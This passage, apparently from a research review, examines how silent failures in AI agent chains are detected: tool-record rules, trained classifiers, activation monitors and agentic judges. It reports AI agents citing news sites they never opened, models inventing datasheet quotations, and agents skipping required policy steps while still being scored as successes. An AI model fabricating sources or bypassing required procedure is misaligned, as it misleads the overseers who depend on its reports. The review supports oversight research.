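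The planner answers the question first, so an error that all three agents would make is counted as the planner's. The result therefore doesn't mean that planning is the hardest job. The repair rates also depend on how many errors an agent receives. Gemini had the lowest rate as executor, but in two of its three chains it was correcting another Gemini, which had made few mistakes. That rate doesn't establish Barrak's conclusion that Gemini is a weak corrector.

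Barrak also reports that "accountable" handoffs, which pass answers on in a checked and consistent format, greatly improved accuracy, but nearly all of the improvement on the programming questions must have come from something else, perhaps a different prompt or answer format. On those questions, a chain of three Claude agents scored 61.4% with simple handoffs and 97.6% with accountable ones. In the accountable chains, Claude's first answers as planner were already right 96.1% of the time, before any handoff, while Claude answering the same questions alone had scored 53.5%. On the logic questions, the accountable chains scored between 0.1 points lower and 3.8 points higher than the simple ones.

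The record of each stage is still useful for debugging, but determining which agent repaired or harmed an answer requires the correct answer, which a running system rarely has. The accountable chains also cost two to three times as much as a single model. Barrak reports median times of up to 20 to 25 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds in the lightest settings.

### What somebody has to know in advance

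The four designs need different knowledge, and the survey chain shows how much this matters:

| Design | What it needs | Effect on the truncated survey |
|---|---|---|
| Maat | The required fields and permitted values | Stops the chain if the contract includes a page count |
| AgentAsk | A clarifier that spots the gap and an agent that can fill it | The researcher can answer only from pages 1 to 20 |
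| ACCORD | A list of actions that change something and a tool that can reach the fact | Finds the rot only if it can read the surveyor's original |
| Accountable handoffs | The right answer, to assign responsibility | Blames the researcher, although the upload failed |

A contract is most useful for repeated work, because a company can write the rules once and apply them to thousands of invoices. It is less useful when later agents can consult the source. In Maat's software workflow, the agents could reread the original specification, and Maat improved the score by less than 1% even on the favourable count.

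Questions and searches need less preparation and can deal with problems that nobody listed. But AgentAsk and ACCORD let the work continue when their questions or searches find nothing, while Maat stops it if a required field is empty. For the survey, a developer could combine the two approaches by requiring a page count, having an agent fetch the original if the count is wrong, and stopping the chain if the agent can't.

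## Checks on how an answer was produced

The coordinator agent that reported the result of the World Cup final got full marks, although it had opened none of the news sites it relied on. Checking the answer can't reveal this, because the answer was right, but checking the tool record can. The tool record logs every tool call an agent makes, with the inputs, the result and the time. The software writes this log, not the model, so an agent can't log a visit to a source it never opened.

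*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs in which an agent gets the right result but breaks the required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check. The paper studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and found violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. An agent that skips a required step and still gets the right result may get a wrong one on the next case.

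### Right values from an unopened datasheet

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from manufacturers' datasheets for electronic components. While testing models for this service, they found that a Qwen model had given the right value for every test item without making any tool calls. It had therefore never opened a datasheet, and it had invented the source passages it quoted. These runs passed a check on the values, and someone noticed the problem only by reading the log.

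The cause was a formatting setting. The developers required answers to follow a fixed template, and the server blocked any text that didn't fit. A tool call doesn't fit the template, so the model couldn't make one and filled in the template without it.

The correct values in the runs without tool calls probably came from the prompt. In a later code review, Ye and Lin found that their prompts had revealed the expected answers, and these runs predate the fix. When they later asked a newer Qwen model for 25 values without giving it any documents, it answered five times and was wrong each time. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 17 times and got seven right, each with an invented quotation. Six of those seven values concerned a widely documented barometer, so Claude had presumably memorised them.

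### Two rules for the tool record

Ye and Lin then built a detector that applies two rules to runs in which the extracted value matches the datasheet:

1. The tool-bypass rule flags a run if the agent made no call to navigate the datasheet, such as opening a section or a page.
2. The skipped-verification rule flags a run if the agent navigated the datasheet but never used the full-text search or the table extractor, the tools it would need for a second look.

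To test these rules, they planted 50 failures. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice for each of the 25 values, once without the navigation tools and once without the search and table tools, and set the answer to a correct value both times. The detector flagged all 50 runs, while a check on the value alone flagged none.

Both results follow from the design. The value check found no errors because every value was correct, and the detector had to succeed because Ye and Lin had removed exactly the tools that its rules check for. They acknowledge this problem with the detector result and say that the detector's ability to catch other failures has not been measured.

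The detector also flagged none of 207 ordinary runs with correct values on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B. This is better evidence, but the runs repeat the same 25 items, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11% per item. The agents used the search and table tools at least once in every run and five times on average, so the second rule fires only when something has gone badly wrong. It also can't distinguish a search made to check a value from one made to find it.

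Neither rule catches an agent that reads the wrong document. In 50 runs on Claude and GPT-5.1, Ye and Lin secretly replaced every datasheet with one for a motor driver. The agents usually declined to answer, but in six runs they gave a value from the wrong datasheet. In one, Claude was asked for a light sensor's operating temperature and copied a row from the motor driver's table. Its tool calls would have satisfied both rules. The benchmark would still catch the wrong value because it has a reference value to compare against, which a running service lacks.

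The survey chain has the same weakness. The researcher agent opened the file, so if it also searched the text, its record would satisfy both rules. Only a rule about the page count would catch the failure.

Even an agent that reads the right datasheet carefully can report a false value if the datasheet is wrong. Ye and Lin tried to check the datasheets against physical measurements, but their apparatus let them test only 2 of 37 values. Both tests were loose and showed only whether a reading fell within a stated range.

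### The detector that engineers actually use

The detector in Infineon's working service leaves out the benchmark's skipped-verification rule and adds two checks that the benchmark never tested. One flags a tool that fails to read the document. The other searches the source for each extracted value, but it raises a flag only if the search crashes, not if it finds nothing. In three runs that Ye and Lin audited, the search failed to find 17 of 84 values, and the service flagged none of them. Some of the 17 may still have been right, for example if the agent had reformatted a number.

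The detector has never raised a flag in live use. This is weak evidence that the service works well, because the log covers only 17 of the 126 jobs so far, and the rules could have fired in only 14 of those. Ye and Lin recommend using such flags to send a run to a person rather than block it automatically.

The log can show which pages the model used only if the agent reads the document through tools. If the developer puts the whole datasheet into the prompt, that record is lost. Reading through tools cost 1.2 times as much with Claude and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.1, and it didn't make the answers more accurate. Ye and Lin therefore advise developers to put the whole document into the prompt whenever it fits. This saves money, but it removes the evidence that their detector needs.

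### Training a classifier on run records

A developer can train a program on the records of earlier runs instead of writing rules by hand. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues did this in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) with two agent systems, one that answers questions about the stock market and one that researches and writes texts. They varied the questions, instructions and models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They took 16 features from each record, such as the number of steps and of tools, the time taken and the amount of text processed.

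A script labelled a run anomalous if the run departed from the path an expert had set for that question, called any agent or tool more than once, or contained an error message.

| Method | What it learns from | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | Normal and anomalous runs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal runs | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
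| K-means clustering | Runs without labels | 85.3% | 83.0% |

The paper reports 4,275 stock-market runs and 894 research runs. The first number is probably a typo for 4,725, which fits both the class counts and the test results. About 62% of those runs were anomalous, so a program that called every run anomalous would be right about 62% of the time.

The scores are high partly because the features nearly contain the labels. A classifier given the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps can often detect whether something was repeated. Step and tool counts were among the most important features for both XGBoost and SVDD.

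Some of the labels are also questionable. An agent that calls a tool a second time to check a suspicious value counts as anomalous, although repeating the call helped agents recover from wrong tool values in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Pathak and colleagues list missing details in the final answer as a silent failure, but none of the three conditions covers them. The survey chain followed its expected path, called each agent once and produced no error message, so the script would label it normal.

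XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous stock-market runs in the test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs typically took a short wrong path without repeated calls or errors, so their features looked normal. This makes them the closest cases to a truly silent failure.

### Comparing detectors with rules that read nothing

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how much of a detector's score a rule could achieve without reading the run. They built SILENT-Bench from τ-bench tasks, in which a run succeeds only if the customer database ends in the right state. Their main test has 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that succeeded in 64 of them.

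Their own detector reads the model's internal activations just before each action. From successful runs, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of the d numbers that make up the activations h. The score for step t is its average distance from normal,

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

and the score for the run is that of its most unusual step. The method needs no examples of failure, but it does need access to the activations, which developers don't have if they use a closed model over the internet.

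The table shows how reliably each method ranks failed runs as more suspicious than successful ones. The scores use the same scale as those for semantic entropy, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
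| LLM judge (Mistral Small 24B) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Counting the steps already scores 0.716, because failed runs in this test tend to be longer. The score of 0.787 is therefore a much smaller improvement over this simple rule than over guessing. On the airline tasks, the activations beat the step count by only 0.014. Naagarajan and Streif emphasise the larger gain over transcript length, although by their own standard the comparison should be with the best simple rule. The activations have a clearer advantage on retail tasks, where counting steps works poorly. They scored only 0.624 in runs without any tool error, where failures are most silent.

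Pathak and colleagues' classifiers also need to be compared with a simple limit on the number of steps. Such a limit might have done almost as well, since step and tool counts were among the classifiers' most important features.

The LLM judge labelled 99% of the runs failures, and its estimated probabilities of failure were no better than chance. Its main problem was that it couldn't open the database, which determined whether a run had succeeded, and a successful run can end with the same polite handover to a human as a failed one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judges and five kinds of prompt on similar transcripts from a later version of τ-bench, and no judge scored above 0.65.

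Even with a score of 0.787, the activation detector raises many false alarms. If 5% of runs fail and it flags 10% of the good ones, only a quarter of the runs it flags are real failures, about the same as for the hypothetical checker in the first section. If 1% fail, the share drops to 6%. Naagarajan and Streif suggest using the detector to decide which runs people should review first.

### Naming the step that went wrong

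Some detectors are also meant to identify the step at which a run failed. Always choosing the last step, regardless of the run's content, was more accurate than using the activation detector. For failed retail runs by Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the detector. For failed airline runs, the figures were 88% and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, and 67% and 31% with the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

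The rule succeeds because of how Naagarajan and Streif labelled the failures. They replayed each failed run and looked for a decisive step, the first action after which the goal was out of reach, such as a wrong change to a booking. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable, so they labelled the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end of the run. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

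A low score on this test therefore doesn't show that a method is useless. GPT-4o often named an earlier step as the root cause, which might help a developer more than learning that the agent gave up at the end. Mistral Small's accuracy on the smaller model's airline runs rose from 41% to 85% when its instructions explained how the labels worked.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule based only on position. On one part of Who&When, another benchmark of agent failures, published methods score between 12.5% and 51.6%, while always naming the first step scores 15.9%, so the best methods must be using some of the content. Always naming the last step may also work less well with better agents. On the later version of τ-bench, GPT-4.1's failures had a confirmed decisive step in 63% of retail cases and 87% of telecoms cases.

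### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge could check an answer much more easily if it could open the customer database. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews evaluators with this kind of access. Unlike an ordinary LLM judge, which sees only what the developer supplies, an agentic judge can open files, query a database, run code or search the web before reaching a verdict, and use each result to decide what to check next.

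An agentic judge can inspect the actual state of a system and look up facts that neither it nor the agent knew. This new evidence can raise the limit on what any checker can detect. The survey also counts panels of judges that discuss one another's findings as agentic judges, but discussion alone adds no outside evidence. A judge with access also has to use it, which the verifier agents in software teams often failed to do.

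You et al. compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on shared benchmarks. On RM-Bench, one agentic judge scored 83.7% and the best ordinary model 73.9%, but the other four agentic judges scored below all three ordinary models. On JudgeBench, the best ordinary model scored 67.7% and the best agentic judge 66.7%. Most of the tasks in these benchmarks involve picking the better of two given answers, so a judge often already has the information it needs and gains little from looking for more.

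Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a more suitable test, *AJ-Bench*, with 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs in areas such as web search and the use of graphical interfaces. Their agentic judge consistently did better than judges limited to the supplied text. They warn that results on the search tasks can vary with the network connection.

Each extra check takes time and money, and the delays add up when one check has to wait for another's result. You et al. see this as an obstacle to using such judges in live systems. Access to tools also exposes the judge to prompt injection, and a judge that can act on a live system may change something by mistake. If it keeps notes between cases, it may store private information or repeat an old error.

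You et al. warn that the judge may also check the wrong claim, find weak evidence or misread a result, and still deliver a verdict that looks well supported. In the survey chain, a judge that opened the truncated copy instead of asking the surveyor for the original would approve the memo and cite page references in support.
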